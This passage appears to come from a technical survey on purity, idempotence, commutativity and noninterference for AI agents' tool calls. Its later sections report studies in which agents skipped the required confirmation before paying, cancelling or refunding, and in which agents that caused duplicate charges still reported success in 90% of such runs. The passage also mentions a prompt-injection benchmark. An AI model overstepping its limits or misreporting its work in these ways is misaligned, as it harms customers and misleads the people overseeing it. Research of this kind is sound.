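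The verification assumed that methods such as "equals" would not change the items stored in these structures. When the tool tested this assumption on the library's own classes, some methods failed because they used caches. Sălcianu and Rinard inspected the affected fields by hand, found that all were caches, and accepted the methods. They acknowledged that this sacrificed soundness, since they were trusting the caches to affect only speed. A proof of observational purity would have justified that trust.

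In *Static vs. Dynamic Purity Analysis*, Dallmeier compared the same static tool with a dynamic one, which records every object that a call creates or modifies as the program runs. The dynamic tool classes a method as impure if any call modifies an object that existed before the call. Dallmeier ran it on all 630 regression tests of AspectJ, a program of about 75,000 lines. It found no side effects in 35% of the methods that the tests ran and the static tool classed as impure.

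Static analysis has to be cautious, so some of that 35% could be false alarms. But in the sample Dallmeier examined, the statement that changed an object was often in a branch that the tests had not taken, or in a version of a method that the program could have called but didn't. Adding more test runs changed the classification of 171 of about 4,200 methods from pure to impure. Both tools looked for weak purity, so the comparison does not show how many of the impure methods were observationally pure.

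Testing can show that a method has a side effect, but it cannot prove that the method has none. A lookup might write to a customer's record only when the database is slow, and the tests may never reproduce that condition. Observational purity is even harder to test, because a change to hidden state may become visible only after a particular series of later calls. Static analysis can cover every run, but no algorithm can decide for every program whether a method has side effects, so a static tool that never misses a side effect must reject some harmless methods.

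Some recent tools accept weaker guarantees to avoid rejecting useful code. *Template-Free Dynamic Invariant Detection* (Arvan, Ernst and Kellogg, 2026) describes Oca, a system that uses a language model to propose conditions that ought to hold in a Java program. Oca inserts these conditions into the program and runs its tests. It does not screen the conditions with a purity analysis, because that would have thrown out many good ones. If a test fails, Oca searches for the condition responsible and disables it. The paper describes the surviving conditions as side-effect-free "modulo the test assertions".

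The observer is the program's test suite, so Oca can miss any effect that the tests don't check. In return, its conditions are more informative. On average, 28% of those that survived called a method specific to the project. Daikon, an older tool that fills in fixed templates, cannot produce such conditions. In samples checked by hand, 18% of Oca's conditions were false in general, compared with 76% of Daikon's. *FlyCatcher* (2026), which generates checks for running programs from their tests, also relies on a language model, in this case to mark the calls that may change the system's state. The stated reason is that purity analyses are hard to scale to large programs.

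### When the answer may change

Under Naumann's definition, an observationally pure method can return different results for the same argument, because it may read public data that other code changes. Arora and colleagues use a stricter definition, under which the same argument must always give the same result, whatever code runs between the calls. A method that looks up a customer's address does not meet this definition even if it changes nothing, because other code may update the address between calls.

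Bao and Rompf (2025), in *Type, Ability, and Effect Systems*, also take the stricter view. They define purity through contexts, much as Morris defined equivalence, and write that what counts as pure "always depends on which aspects one is able to observe". For them, pure code must finish and give a fixed result, so even reading a variable that other code can change is impure. Creating a temporary variable, changing it and reading it back is still pure if no other code can access the variable.

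Bao and Rompf use this definition to compare programming languages' built-in purity checks by how much truly pure code each accepts. Effect systems track the impure operations that code performs, whereas capability systems track access to the objects that make such operations possible. Each approach accepts some code that the other rejects, so Bao and Rompf combine the two.

*Reasoning about Interior Mutability in Rust using Library-Defined Capabilities* (2024) divides pure Rust functions into three classes by the memory their results may depend on. Some Rust objects can change through a second reference while the first appears read-only. A verifier must therefore determine both whether a function changed anything and when its earlier results may no longer hold.

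A definition of purity must also specify when the observer looks. In *Pure Methods for roDOT*, Dort, Li and colleagues (2024) designed a type system for a small model of the language Scala. They gave a computer-checked proof that a method in this system changes no existing object if it receives only read-only references. Their definition compares the heap at every step of the call, so a method may overwrite a field with the value it already holds, but it may not change the field and then restore it. An observer who looked only after the call would accept both. For a tool that several agents can use at the same time, the stricter rule is safer, because another agent might read the field before the method restores it.

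### Effects that the definition leaves out

Barnett and colleagues ignore timing, memory use and power consumption, so the speed-up from a cache does not count as an effect. Java programs can also detect discarded objects indirectly, through pauses while the system clears them away or through errors when memory runs out. Barnett and colleagues set this aside by assuming unlimited memory.

Cok and Leavens mention a subtler case, in which running a weakly pure assertion can change a Java object's hash code, a number that may depend on the state of the heap. They argue that programs need only equal objects to have equal hash codes. A program that printed the codes could still reveal whether the assertion had run.

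The log file that Barnett and colleagues count as unobservable is a harder case, because people usually keep logs in order to read them. They are right if the only observer is the rest of the program. But their model can also represent a program's output as an object that holds everything sent out, in order. If the log belongs to that object and outsiders can see it, each new line changes what they see, and a method that writes to the log is impure.

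Cok and Leavens note that someone outside a program sees only its inputs and outputs, so all of its internal data is hidden. Within the program are further layers, each hiding information from the next. They leave these layers to future work.

### The five effects of get_customer

We can apply the definition to get_customer by treating the customer service as the class C and its tools as C's methods. Everything else is outside C, including the colleagues who look at a customer's page.

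| Effect of get_customer | Compatible with observational purity? |
|---|---|
| (a) Stores the record in a private cache | Yes, if cached records always match the database |
| (b) Updates the "last viewed" date | No, because colleagues can see the date |
| (c) Adds a line to the access log | Yes, if nothing outside the service can read the log |
| (d) Uses one of 100 shared requests | No, because a later request may fail |
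| (e) Sends the address to a mapping service | Only if the model leaves out outgoing messages |

The cache in (a) works like the table in class C. The invariant is that each cached record equals the one in the database, so any tool that changes an address must also update or clear the cached copy. If another application writes to the database directly, the invariant can fail even though every tool in the service is correct. A new tool that reported the number of cached records would have the same effect as leak().

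For (b), the states before and after the call differ in a date that colleagues can see, so no simulation can relate the two states. The log in (c) can count as hidden state until the company gives auditors a way to read it, after which get_customer is impure for them.

The quota in (d) rules out purity even if nobody can read the counter. Suppose one request remains. A call to get_customer uses it, and the definition requires R to relate the states before and after the call. But another lookup would succeed in the state before and fail in the state after, which violates preservation because get_customer itself reveals the counter. This argument requires the model to treat a refusal as a returned error. If the model instead treats a refused request as one that never finishes, the preservation condition ignores it, and a proof of purity could wrongly succeed.

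In a model that contains only stored data, effect (e) doesn't make get_customer fail the test. If the model also includes an output object that the mapping company can read, get_customer fails because the call adds a message to that object.

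## Deleting, repeating and reordering calls: discardability, idempotence and commutativity

A call that fails the test for observational purity, such as get_customer, may still be safe to repeat after a timeout or to move ahead of another call. Deleting, repeating and reordering a call each need a separate guarantee, and many calls have only one or two of them.

Let u and v stand for sequences of calls, and write u ≈ v when an observer O cannot tell them apart:

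O(s·u·β) = O(s·v·β), for every state s and every later sequence β.

Writing c;d for c followed by d, we can define the guarantees as follows:

| Property for O | Equation | What a runtime may do |
|---|---|---|
| c is discardable | c ≈ nothing | leave c out |
| c is idempotent | c;c ≈ c | make c twice in a row |
| c and d commute | c;d ≈ d;c | swap c and d |

If nobody uses a call's result, the call is discardable for O exactly when it is side-effect-free for O. Each property can hold for one observer and fail for another. If an agent calls get_customer twice on the same day, a colleague sees the same last-viewed date as after one call, so the call is idempotent for the colleague. But an auditor sees two lines in the log and the mapping company receives two messages, so the call is not idempotent for them.

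Führmann's *Varieties of Effects* builds on earlier work by Hayo Thielecke to classify pieces of code by the equations they satisfy. A programmer can rely on these equations without knowing which effects are involved. The more traditional method is to list the effects a language allows, such as writing to a variable, and then work out which changes to a program are safe.

### What follows from being discardable

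If O ignores results, a discardable call is also idempotent and commutes with every other call. To show that it is idempotent, treat the second c as part of the later sequence and delete the first:

O(s·c·c·β) = O(s·c·β).

To show that c commutes with another call d, delete c from both orders:

O(s·c·d·β) = O(s·d·β) and O(s·d·c·β) = O(s·d·β).

The left-hand equation treats d as part of the later sequence, and the right-hand one treats s·d as the starting state. Both c;d and d;c are therefore equivalent to d alone. The proof works only because the definition covers every state and every later sequence. Deleting c from one recorded run and finding no difference doesn't show that c is idempotent or commutes with anything.

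The implication fails when the calls' results are taken into account. Suppose c reads a customer's address and d changes it from Lyon to Paris. The read returns Lyon if it runs before the write and Paris if it runs after. So c does not commute with d, even though it is discardable, meaning that removing it would make no difference if its result went unused.

Führmann's equations include results. In simplified notation:

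```
discardable:   x := c; return nothing
               = return nothing

copyable:      x := c; return (x, x)
               = x := c; y := c; return (x, y)

commuting:     x := c; y := d; return (x, y)
               = y := d; x := c; return (x, y)
```

A copyable call is idempotent in a stronger sense, because the second call must also return the same answer as the first. Drawing a random number is discardable but not copyable, since two draws may differ. Reading a variable is both discardable and copyable, but it does not commute with writing to that variable. Setting a variable to a fixed value is copyable but not discardable.

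Führmann also identifies what a discardable call needs in order to commute with everything when results count. He calls c *distributive* if, after c and any other call d, making c again changes nothing and returns the same answer as before:

c;d ≈ c;d;c, where the program on the right uses the answer from the last c.

If c is both discardable and distributive, c;d can be reordered as d;c. Adding another c at the end gives c;d;c. The program then takes its answer from the last c, so the first can be deleted, which leaves d;c. Reading a field that no call can change is distributive, but reading an address is not, because d may change the address.

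### Calls that separate the three properties

Trofimov and Novikov (2026), in *When Tool Calls Succeed but Workflows Fail*, point out that an increment commutes but is not idempotent, while a deletion is idempotent but does not commute. The table below adds examples for the remaining combinations. It assumes an observer who sees all the stored data but ignores the calls' results.

| Call | Other calls available | Discardable | Idempotent | Commutes with the others |
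|---|---|---|---|---|
| Look up a phone number, changing nothing | any | yes | yes | yes |
| Add the label "VIP" to a customer | add other labels | no | yes | yes |
| Add 1 to a visit count | add other amounts | no | no | yes |
| Delete a customer | create the same customer | no | yes | no |
| Append a line to a note | append other lines | no | no | no |

Discardable calls always have the other two properties here, so these five rows cover every possible combination. In the fourth row, deleting the customer and then creating it leaves a customer in the database, while creating it and then deleting it leaves none.

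A sequence of idempotent calls need not be idempotent. Suppose a customer record has fields for the previous, current and next address, containing Nice, Lyon and Paris. One call copies the current address into "previous", and another copies the next address into "current". Each is idempotent. Running them in that order makes the previous address Lyon and the current one Paris. Running the pair again replaces Lyon with Paris, so the record no longer contains Lyon.

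Führmann notes that copyable code is the only class in his scheme that sequencing can break in this way. The problem disappears if the two calls commute, because then c;d;c;d ≈ c;c;d;d ≈ c;d. A runtime that restarts a whole workflow after a failure therefore needs to know whether the calls commute, in addition to having an "idempotent" label on each tool.

### When repeating an idempotent call causes trouble

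A call can be idempotent in its effect on the state and still return a different answer the second time. The first request to delete a customer might return "deleted" and the second "customer not found". An observer of the database sees no difference between one request and two, but an agent that missed the first reply may conclude that it had the wrong customer number and look for another customer to delete. In *Small agents should know what their tools do*, a tool counts as idempotent if calling it twice leaves the same state as calling it once. This deletion would qualify, but it is not copyable in Führmann's sense because the two replies differ.

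Another party may also act between the two calls. Suppose an agent sets a customer's address to Lyon, but the reply gets lost. A colleague then corrects the address to Paris. The agent repeats its call and changes the address back to Lyon. Idempotence covers only c;c, but the sequence here is c;d;c, where d is the colleague's correction.

The retry is harmless only if c;d;c is equivalent to c;d, which is Führmann's distributive condition applied to one particular d. An idempotent call meets this condition whenever it commutes with d, because then c;d;c ≈ c;c;d ≈ c;d. Setting the address to Lyon is idempotent, but it does not commute with setting the address to Paris.

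A service can prevent the overwriting by accepting a change only if the address is still the one the agent last read. Alternatively, the client can attach a label, called an idempotency key, to a request and send it again with any retry. When the service receives the same key again, it returns the original response without repeating the change, so the colleague's correction stays in place.

### Two withdrawals from one account

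Commutativity is a property of a pair of calls, and it often depends on the state. Suppose Ana and Ben each try to withdraw 60 from a shared account that can't go below zero.

| Opening balance | Who asks first | Ana | Ben | Final balance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | Ana | paid | paid | 80 |
| 200 | Ben | paid | paid | 80 |
| 100 | Ana | paid | refused | 40 |
| 100 | Ben | refused | paid | 40 |

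The two withdrawals of 60 commute if the account holds at least 120, because both succeed, or less than 60, because both fail. For any balance in between, only the first succeeds, so the order determines who gets the money. With a starting balance of 100, someone who sees only the balance can't detect the order, because the balance ends at 40 either way. If Ben had asked for 50 instead, the final balance would be 40 or 50, and the same observer could tell who came first.

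This problem arises in databases that run several transactions at once. A transaction is a group of operations that should take effect completely or not at all, and the overall outcome should be the same as if the transactions had run one at a time in some order. *Commutativity-based concurrency control for abstract data types* (Weihl, 1988) gives two algorithms for objects that programs use only through a fixed set of operations, such as an account with deposits and withdrawals. The algorithms can use the results that operations return to decide which operations conflict, so more transactions can run together.

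Knowing whether a withdrawal from the account succeeded helps the database decide whether it can move the withdrawal past a deposit. A withdrawal that succeeded before a deposit would also have succeeded after it, so the database can move it later. A withdrawal that succeeded after a deposit might have failed before it, so the database can't always move it earlier. A rule that ignored results would have to treat every withdrawal as conflicting with every deposit.

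Whether two operations conflict also depends on how the system undoes abandoned work. In a follow-up, Weihl compared updating the data in place with deferring updates until a transaction finishes, and found that the two need "subtly different notions of commutativity". Suppose again that the balance is 100. With updates in place, Ben's withdrawal fails because the balance is already down to 40. Both withdrawals can succeed only if the balance was at least 120, and then their order makes no difference. With deferred updates, the system may check each withdrawal against the original 100 and approve both, so it has to treat two successful withdrawals as a conflict. The same would apply to a runtime that holds back an agent's writes until the task is complete.

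### Interfaces that reveal the order of calls

Clements, Kaashoek and colleagues (2017), in *The Scalable Commutativity Rule*, used commutativity to make software run faster on processors with many cores. Their definition handles state-dependence by looking at whole histories of calls and replies. Let X be what has happened so far, Y a group of calls with their replies, and Z anything that might come later. Y commutes after X if, for every permitted reordering Y′ and every Z,

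X;Y;Z is a correct history exactly when X;Y′;Z is.

X puts the system into a particular state, and Z covers any later call that might reveal the order. The same must also hold for every initial part of each reordering. The observer here is anyone who uses the interface.

Two calls that create files in different folders normally commute. If the disk has room for only one more file, whichever call comes second fails, so the order matters unless one of the files already exists. Clements and colleagues argue that a definition requiring calls to commute in every state would exclude all but trivial operations.

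Replies can also make calls conflict unnecessarily. Two calls that each subtract 1 from a counter and return the new value do not commute, because the caller that gets the higher number must have gone first. They would commute if they returned nothing. Similarly, a lookup that reported how many requests were left in the hour would reveal the order of users' lookups, even when plenty of quota remained.

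Under the rule, whenever calls commute, some implementation can run them without any core writing to memory that another core is using. Clements and colleagues built a tool that works out when pairs of operating-system calls commute and generates tests for those cases. Linux avoided these memory conflicts in 17,206 of 26,238 tests (66%), and their experimental system, designed with the rule in mind, avoided them in 26,115. In most of the tests where their system still had conflicts, two calls made the same idempotent update, and a conflict-free design would have slowed down more common operations.

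These results show that programmers can often make commuting calls run independently, but they guarantee only that such an implementation could exist. A third of the tests found conflicts in Linux even though the calls commuted. If two tool calls commute, that is a reason for an agent's runtime to allow either order, but the service may still be unable to handle both at the same time.

### Repetition after a failure

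Ramalingam and Vaswani's *Fault Tolerance via Idempotence* (2013) studies services in which messages get lost and processes crash partway through a task. Its main example transfers money between two banks by debiting one account and then crediting the other. If the process crashes, its replacement may have no record of which steps have already happened. If each step is idempotent, the replacement can safely repeat them all.

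Ramalingam and Vaswani's definition compares real runs of a service with those of an ideal system, where nothing crashes and each distinct request starts only one computation. A service is *observationally idempotent* if, for every real run, some ideal run has the same sequence of requests and responses. The observer sees changes to the stored tables only through later responses, such as the answer to a balance enquiry. Comparing final states, by contrast, can miss differences in the responses. Ramalingam and Vaswani do allow the service to send the same response twice, because its recipients can also be designed to tolerate duplicates.

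The definition still allows a serious failure. Suppose the transfer service ignores any request it has seen before. If it crashes between the debit and the credit, the customer's retry has no effect and the money never arrives. The service still satisfies the definition because an ideal run could also be halfway through the transfer, and the observer cannot tell whether an unfinished transfer will ever finish. Ramalingam and Vaswani therefore introduce a stronger condition, based on bisimulation, that requires the real system to always remain able to produce the responses that the ideal one could.

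Their solution gives each request a unique identifier and records each completed step in the same table as the data it changes. When the service repeats a request, it skips the recorded steps and runs the rest. The method needs no central coordinator. They implemented it for Microsoft's Azure cloud platform and found no statistically significant slowdown compared with handwritten code.

### Removing unnecessary calls

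Agents often make unnecessary calls. *Small agents should know what their tools do* tests this in EffectWorld, a simulated environment with office tools, used for training and testing, and an online shop, used only for testing. Each tool declares whether it is idempotent, much as MCP allows, and which resources it reads and writes (its footprint). For example, update_event reads and writes one calendar event, while find_events reads all of them. If one call writes to something that another reads or writes, EffectWorld keeps them in order. Otherwise, it may run them at the same time.

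This test for commutativity is cautious. It would count adding two labels to the same customer as a conflict, although the order makes no difference. The test also relies on complete declarations. If the footprint of get_customer listed only the customer record, the analysis would omit the shared quota.

EffectWorld's optimiser removes calls such as reads whose results the agent never uses. It accepts a shorter sequence only if replaying it reaches the same final state with no new tool errors, and it never deletes a write. Without this last rule, it could delete two writes that cancel out, such as adding an item to a shopping basket and then removing it, even if someone looked at the basket in between.

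The replay test is much weaker than discardability because it covers only one starting state and one sequence of later calls. It also checks only for new errors. Suppose a lookup uses up the shared quota and another user's lookup then fails. Deleting the first lookup removes that error. If the final records are the same, the test could classify the first lookup as unnecessary, even though the other user would see a different result without it.

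The researchers used efficient sequences of calls to train small language models further. The success rate of one model with four billion parameters rose from 53% to 99% on the kinds of office task it had trained on, from 52% to 81% on a harder office test that included new kinds of task, and from 74% to 83% in the shop. Its unnecessary calls in the shop fell from 0.86 to 0.63 per task.

Its caution with irreversible actions carried over less well. The rules require the agent to get the user's confirmation before it pays, cancels or refunds. In 547 shopping tasks, the original model broke this rule 7 times and the trained model 24 times. Writing each tool's declared effect into its description and varying the tools' names during training reduced the violations only to 19. Three methods of training against bad examples, such as unnecessary calls and repeated writes, reduced them to between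 5 and 16, but also lowered the success rate on shopping tasks by 12 to 21 percentage points compared with the same amount of ordinary extra training. One of these methods led to 53 violations when the researchers repeated the training with a different random seed. The models had at most four billion parameters, so larger ones may generalise better.

### Repeating a write when the outcome is unknown

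*Where Does Exactly-Once Live?* (Li, 2026) tests what agents do when a call times out, which EffectWorld does not. Li ran nine models through 25,930 simulated tasks, such as charging customers or announcing a software release, and introduced faults into the services. Li normally instructed the models to make each action happen exactly once, and used a hidden ledger to count how often it took effect.

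Agents mostly avoided duplicate writes when they could find out what had happened. If a service carried out a write but its reply got lost, the six strongest models duplicated the write only 0.5% of the time, because they checked before trying again. Two weaker models duplicated it 18% of the time. When the timed-out request was still on its way, the strongest models duplicated it in 56% of cases. They checked, found nothing and sent it again, and then both requests took effect. If the network delivered a request twice, the duplication rate was 74%, and the agent had no reason to suspect a problem because it saw an ordinary success message.

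Li proves that checking alone cannot solve the problem of late requests. Suppose an agent always finishes its task within ten minutes if the original request is lost, which requires it to resend the request within that time. Now suppose the original is slow and will arrive after twenty minutes. Until it arrives, the agent can observe only what it would if the request were lost, so it resends the request and the action happens twice. The proof assumes that the write is not idempotent and that the service does not accept idempotency keys.

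Waiting helps if the agent knows how long a request can take. When late requests always took effect after 90 seconds, checking after two minutes gave the correct number of actions in 99% of cases. When the delay varied between 40 seconds and two hours, even waiting an hour gave the correct number in only 84% of cases, and the average task took 50 minutes. When idempotency keys were available and software attached them automatically, the number was correct in 94% of cases and the average task took a minute and a half.

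Across the main set of faults, offering an idempotency key on every write cut duplicates from 28% to 4%, even though the agents were not told to use one. In the tests with late requests, none of the 432 retries that kept the original key caused a duplicate. The duplicates came from agents that had sent the first request without a key or made up a new key for the retry, for instance by adding "-retry1" to the old one.

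Software that generates keys automatically has to decide whether two identical requests are a retry or two separate orders. Mansoor, Phadke and Rana (2026), in *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures*, compute the key from the agent, the action, its contents and the time period. If an agent deliberately placed the same order twice within one period, the service would treat the second as a duplicate. If the agent itself repeated a failed call in the next period, the key would be new and the service would act again.

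Mansoor and colleagues combine keys with a check before every retry, and report far fewer duplicates. But the comparison favours their method, because they told the baseline agent to retry without checking or using keys. When Li tested a similar check without the keys, it made no difference to one of the strongest models, which already checked before retrying.

Some safeguards made matters worse. Software that automatically repeated failed requests, as many client programs do, cut the share of tasks with the correct number of actions from 72% to 50%. When another safeguard notified the agent that it would check before any retry, one strong model asked a human operator for help less often, and its rate of duplicates after late requests rose from 50% to 71%. Agents also duplicated fewer writes when they had no way to check (13%) than when they had one (about 30%), because they usually asked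 the operator instead.

Refusing to retry isn't a complete solution either. Trofimov and Novikov describe a payment whose outcome is unknown. If the runtime pays again, the customer may pay twice. If it assumes success, the invoice may remain unpaid. If it issues a refund to be safe, it may refund a payment that never happened. They recommend a refund tool that itself checks the original payment, since the service has access to information the runtime lacks.

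Li counts a duplicate even if the agent later reverses it, because "a refunded double charge was still charged". Someone who compared only final balances would miss the duplicate charge, but the customer might see both the charge and the refund. The user may not hear about either. The agent reported that it had completed the task in 90% of the main test's runs that produced a duplicate.

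## Noninterference: whether one party's actions make any difference to what another sees

An agent with access to a company's systems can make many kinds of call, and the company may want a guarantee that whatever the agent does, a particular person sees no difference. Goguen and Meseguer (1982) defined this guarantee in *Security Policies and Security Models* and called it noninterference.

Earlier security models mostly set rules for which files each user could read or write. Rushby (*Noninterference, Transitivity, and Channel-Control Security Policies*, 1992) objects that designers could follow the letter of such rules and still build an obviously insecure system. Noninterference instead defines the goal and leaves designers to choose how to achieve it.

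### Purging a party's actions

Take a machine that starts in state s0. Each action belongs to a party and moves the machine to a new state, and a policy lists which parties may affect which others. To test the policy for one observer, take any sequence α of actions and delete every action by a party that may not affect that observer. Rushby calls the remaining sequence purge(α). If O gives the observer's view, the system is secure for that observer when

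O(s0·α) = O(s0·purge(α)), for every sequence α.

For example, suppose the agent is not allowed to affect a colleague who sees the status light for the shared request quota. Three requests remain. The agent looks up a customer, then the colleague does, then the agent does again.

| Step | Requests left, full run | Light | Requests left, purged run | Light |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 3 | green | 3 | green |
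| Agent's lookup | 2 | green | deleted | green |
| Colleague's lookup | 1 | green | 2 | green |
| Agent's lookup | 0 | red | deleted | green |

The light ends up red in one run and green in the other, so the system violates the policy.

Goguen and Meseguer also let a policy restrict particular commands instead of whole parties. If the commands that create, change and delete a file are not allowed to affect a certain user, nothing anyone does with them can change what that user reads from the file. If the file did not exist at the start, the user will always be told that it doesn't exist.

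Noninterference is closely related to side-effect freedom. Suppose the system is secure for the observer, and let c be any call by a party that may not affect that observer. Then, for any sequences α and β,

O(s0·α·c·β) = O(s0·purge(α·β)) = O(s0·α·β).

The sequences with and without c have the same purge, so both equalities hold, and c is side-effect-free for the observer in every state the system can reach. Conversely, if all forbidden calls are side-effect-free, we can delete them one at a time without changing the observer's view, so the system is secure.

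### Checking one step at a time

Nobody can test every sequence of actions, so Rushby gives three conditions on single steps that together guarantee security, in a version of Goguen and Meseguer's "unwinding theorem". For each observer, the person writing the proof chooses a relation ~ between states, where s ~ t means that s and t look the same to that observer. The conditions are:

- **Output consistency:** if s ~ t, then O(s) = O(t).
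- **Step consistency:** if s ~ t, then s·a ~ t·a for every action a.
- **Local respect:** if the party making a may not affect the observer, then s ~ s·a.

The proof compares the full run with the purged run step by step. Both start in s0. If the next action is permitted, both runs take it, and step consistency keeps their states related. If it is forbidden, only the full run takes it, and local respect keeps the states related. At the end, output consistency gives the observer the same view of both runs.

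Suppose the service gives the agent and the colleague separate quotas, and the colleague's light depends only on the colleague's quota. Let s ~ t mean that the colleague has the same number of requests left in both states. All three conditions hold, because the agent's lookups don't change that number and the colleague's lookups lower it equally in both states. With a shared quota, no relation would satisfy all three, because local respect would require relating a state with one request left to a state with none, and the light differs between them.

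These conditions closely match the definition of observational purity by Barnett and colleagues, in which a relation R connects heaps that code outside a class cannot tell apart:

| Observational purity | Unwinding |
|---|---|
| Related heaps look the same from outside | Output consistency |
| Every method preserves the relation | Step consistency |
| Evaluating the expression leaves a heap related to the original | Local respect |

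Purity and noninterference differ mainly in who the observer is. Purity protects all code outside the class, including the code that made the call, whereas noninterference protects only the parties named in the policy. If the agent and the colleague have separate quotas, the agent's lookups do not interfere with the colleague, but they are not observationally pure, because the agent can run out of requests.

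Rushby requires ~ to be an equivalence relation. Von Oheimb's *Information Flow Control Revisited* shows that a version of the theorem holds without this requirement. Rushby also proves that every secure system satisfies the three conditions for some choice of relations if its policy is an ordinary multilevel one, such as a policy that keeps top-secret information from users with lower clearances.

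### Deleting a call or changing its arguments

Many researchers define noninterference by varying a secret instead of deleting an action. Purdue University's *Non-interference and Non-deducibility*, a set of lecture notes, gives both versions. For a program f with a secret input x and a public input z, the variation version requires

f(x, z) = f(y, z), for all x, y and z.

For tool calls, let c(x) be a call with argument x. If deleting the call never changes the observer's view, whatever its argument, then changing the argument cannot change the view either:

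O(s·c(x)·β) = O(s·β) = O(s·c(y)·β).

Van der Meyden (2012), in *Architectural Refinement and Notions of Intransitive Noninterference*, states the same idea for whole sequences. Any two sequences with the same purge must give the observer the same view. This condition is equivalent to the original definition.

The converse is false. Suppose a lookup tool's only effect is to add the line "customer viewed" to a log, whichever customer the agent asks for. An auditor who reads the log sees the same line for customer 7 as for customer 8, so varying the argument makes no difference. But deleting the call removes the line, so the auditor can tell that the agent looked up a customer, though not which one.

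The variation version is enough if the company only wants to keep the customer's identity from the auditor. A runtime that makes speculative calls needs the deletion version, because that version tests whether an unnecessary call would leave any trace.

Neither version covers secrets that are in the system at the start. Suppose the database initially contains a confidential note about a customer, and a button on the colleague's screen displays it. The system passes the purge test, since the colleague sees the note whether or not the agent does anything. Purdue University lists the underlying assumption that the initial state holds nothing sensitive and secrets arrive only through commands. Von Oheimb calls the missing guarantee "nonleakage". It compares two runs with the same actions, starting from states that differ only in information the observer should not learn. Von Oheimb used it to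 analyse the confidentiality of an Infineon security chip, where the secrets in the chip's state mattered more than whether anyone could see particular actions.

### Why one run is never enough

An auditor can check some security rules, such as "never write to the network after reading a file", by examining each run's trace separately. *Hyperproperties* (Clarkson and Schneider, 2009) calls such a rule a trace property. Noninterference can't be checked this way, because whether a run is acceptable depends on what the system would do in another run. It is a hyperproperty, the paper's term for a requirement on the whole set of a system's possible runs.

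A preview of a tool call, however detailed, therefore cannot establish noninterference. If the preview shows a green light after the lookup, the user still doesn't know what colour the light would have been without the lookup. A monitor that watches a single run has the same limitation. It can still guarantee noninterference by blocking every run that breaks a stricter rule, but it will also block some harmless runs.

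Clarkson and Schneider also show that a system can lose noninterference when its designers make it more specific. Suppose a specification allows a program to output 0, 1 or the value of a secret bit, choosing unpredictably. The possible outputs are 0 and 1 whatever the secret is. A programmer could implement this specification by always outputting the secret bit. The specification allows every run of this program, but the outputs depend on the secret.

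One way to check two runs is to combine them into one program, a method called self-composition. The verifier makes a copy of the program, renames all of its variables and runs the copy after the original. The following example adapts a program from Purdue University's notes, with x secret and y and z public:

```
P:    if x > 0 then z := y + y else z := 2 * y
P′:   if x′ > 0 then z′ := y′ + y′ else z′ := 2 * y′
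```

If y = y′ at the start of P; P′, then z = z′ at the end, whatever x and x′ are. This is an ordinary statement about one longer program, so existing verification tools can try to prove it. It is true here because both branches double y. If the second branch tripled y instead, the statement would be false, because starting with y = y′ = 1, x = 1 and x′ = 0 would give z = 2 and z′ = 3.

We can apply self-composition to a tool call by treating the choice of whether to make the call as a secret yes-or-no input. One copy makes the call, the other skips it, and both then run the same later calls. A verifier has to show that the observer sees the same thing in both copies, for every starting state and every sequence of later calls.

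Clarkson and Schneider prove that this kind of reduction works for any requirement that a fixed number of finite runs can refute. Some definitions of noninterference for nondeterministic systems fall outside this class because they require only that a suitable matching run be possible. No finite set of observed runs can refute that requirement, since a matching run might still occur.

Testing pairs of runs is easier than proving noninterference for all of them, but it can only find violations. Alpay and Alpay (2026), in *AgentSecBench*, keep the user's request fixed and change the untrusted text that the agent reads, such as a retrieved document. They measure how much more often the agent reveals a planted marker or proposes a forbidden action when the text contains an attack. They acknowledge that an agent with no violations may still be insecure, partly because it could paraphrase a secret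 without printing the marker.

### When the agent reacts to what it reads

The definition of a side-effect-free call holds later calls fixed. If an agent looks up a customer at the Lyon office and then emails that office, the email does not count as an effect of the lookup, even though the office would never have received it if the agent had not looked up the address. We could instead judge the agent's whole strategy, its rule for choosing each call from what it has seen so far, by comparing the agent with and without access to the lookup tool. The agent sends different emails when it has access.

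A tool's developer can reasonably certify its effects only with the agent's later calls held fixed, because the agent's strategy for choosing those calls depends on the model, its instructions and the other tools it can use. A company that deploys the agent also needs to know about that strategy. McLean, in *Security Models and Information Flow*, similarly concludes that a security model that handles causes properly has to treat human users' programs as inputs to the system.

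If the system is deterministic and none of the agent's possible calls affects the observer, the agent's strategy can't affect the observer either. Any strategy produces some sequence of calls, and the purge condition covers them all. This argument can fail when the system makes random choices, as Wittbold and Johnson showed in 1990. Clark and Hunt (2008), in *Non-Interference for Deterministic Interactive Programs*, explain the problem with a short program. In terms of an agent and a colleague, the program shows the agent a random bit, asks the agent to enter a bit, and shows the colleague whether the two differ:

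| Random bit shown to the agent | Agent enters | Colleague sees |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 |

The program is secure under a definition based on possible inputs, because the agent could have entered either bit whatever the colleague sees. But the agent can still send the colleague any message. It enters the opposite of the bit it has just seen to send a 1, and the same bit to send a 0. It couldn't do this if it had to enter its bit before seeing the random one.

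A sender can leak data without intending to. In another of Clark and Hunt's examples, a website takes Alice's credit card number and gives her a "special offer" code to enter later for a discount. The code is her encrypted card number. When she enters it, the site decrypts the number and sends it to Bob. An agent that copies a code from one tool's result into the next tool's arguments could leak data in the same way.

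Clark and Hunt prove that strategies make no difference for deterministic programs, because the sender could in principle have predicted every output and planned all the inputs in advance. Fixing the random bits makes a randomized program deterministic, so we can test it by comparing runs that use the same bits. This test rejects the program above, because with the random bit fixed, the colleague's bit changes with the agent's. But it also rejects the safe version, in which the agent must enter its bit first. A definition based on strategies distinguishes the two. *The Complexity of Synchronous Notions of Information Flow Security* shows that an algorithm can decide whether a system satisfies such a definition, provided the system is finite and all parties share a clock.

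### Policies with an intermediary

Many companies would let an agent affect a customer only through a human reviewer. Such a policy is intransitive, because the agent may affect the reviewer and the reviewer may affect the customer, but the agent may not affect the customer directly. Rushby's main example is an encryption device. Messages may pass from its private side to the public network only through the component that encrypts them, or through a bypass for the address headers.

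The original purge does not work for these policies. Consider three steps:

1. The agent writes draft A.
2. The reviewer sends the current draft to the customer.
3. The agent writes draft B.

Purging deletes both of the agent's actions, which leaves the reviewer with nothing to send. The customer's view changes, so the system is insecure under the definition, even though the reviewer approved the message.

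Haigh and Young corrected this by keeping an action if later actions could carry its effects to the observer through permitted steps. Their version keeps draft A, because the reviewer acted after the agent wrote it, and deletes draft B. The customer receives draft A in both runs, so the system passes. If draft B reached the customer without the reviewer acting again, the system would fail.

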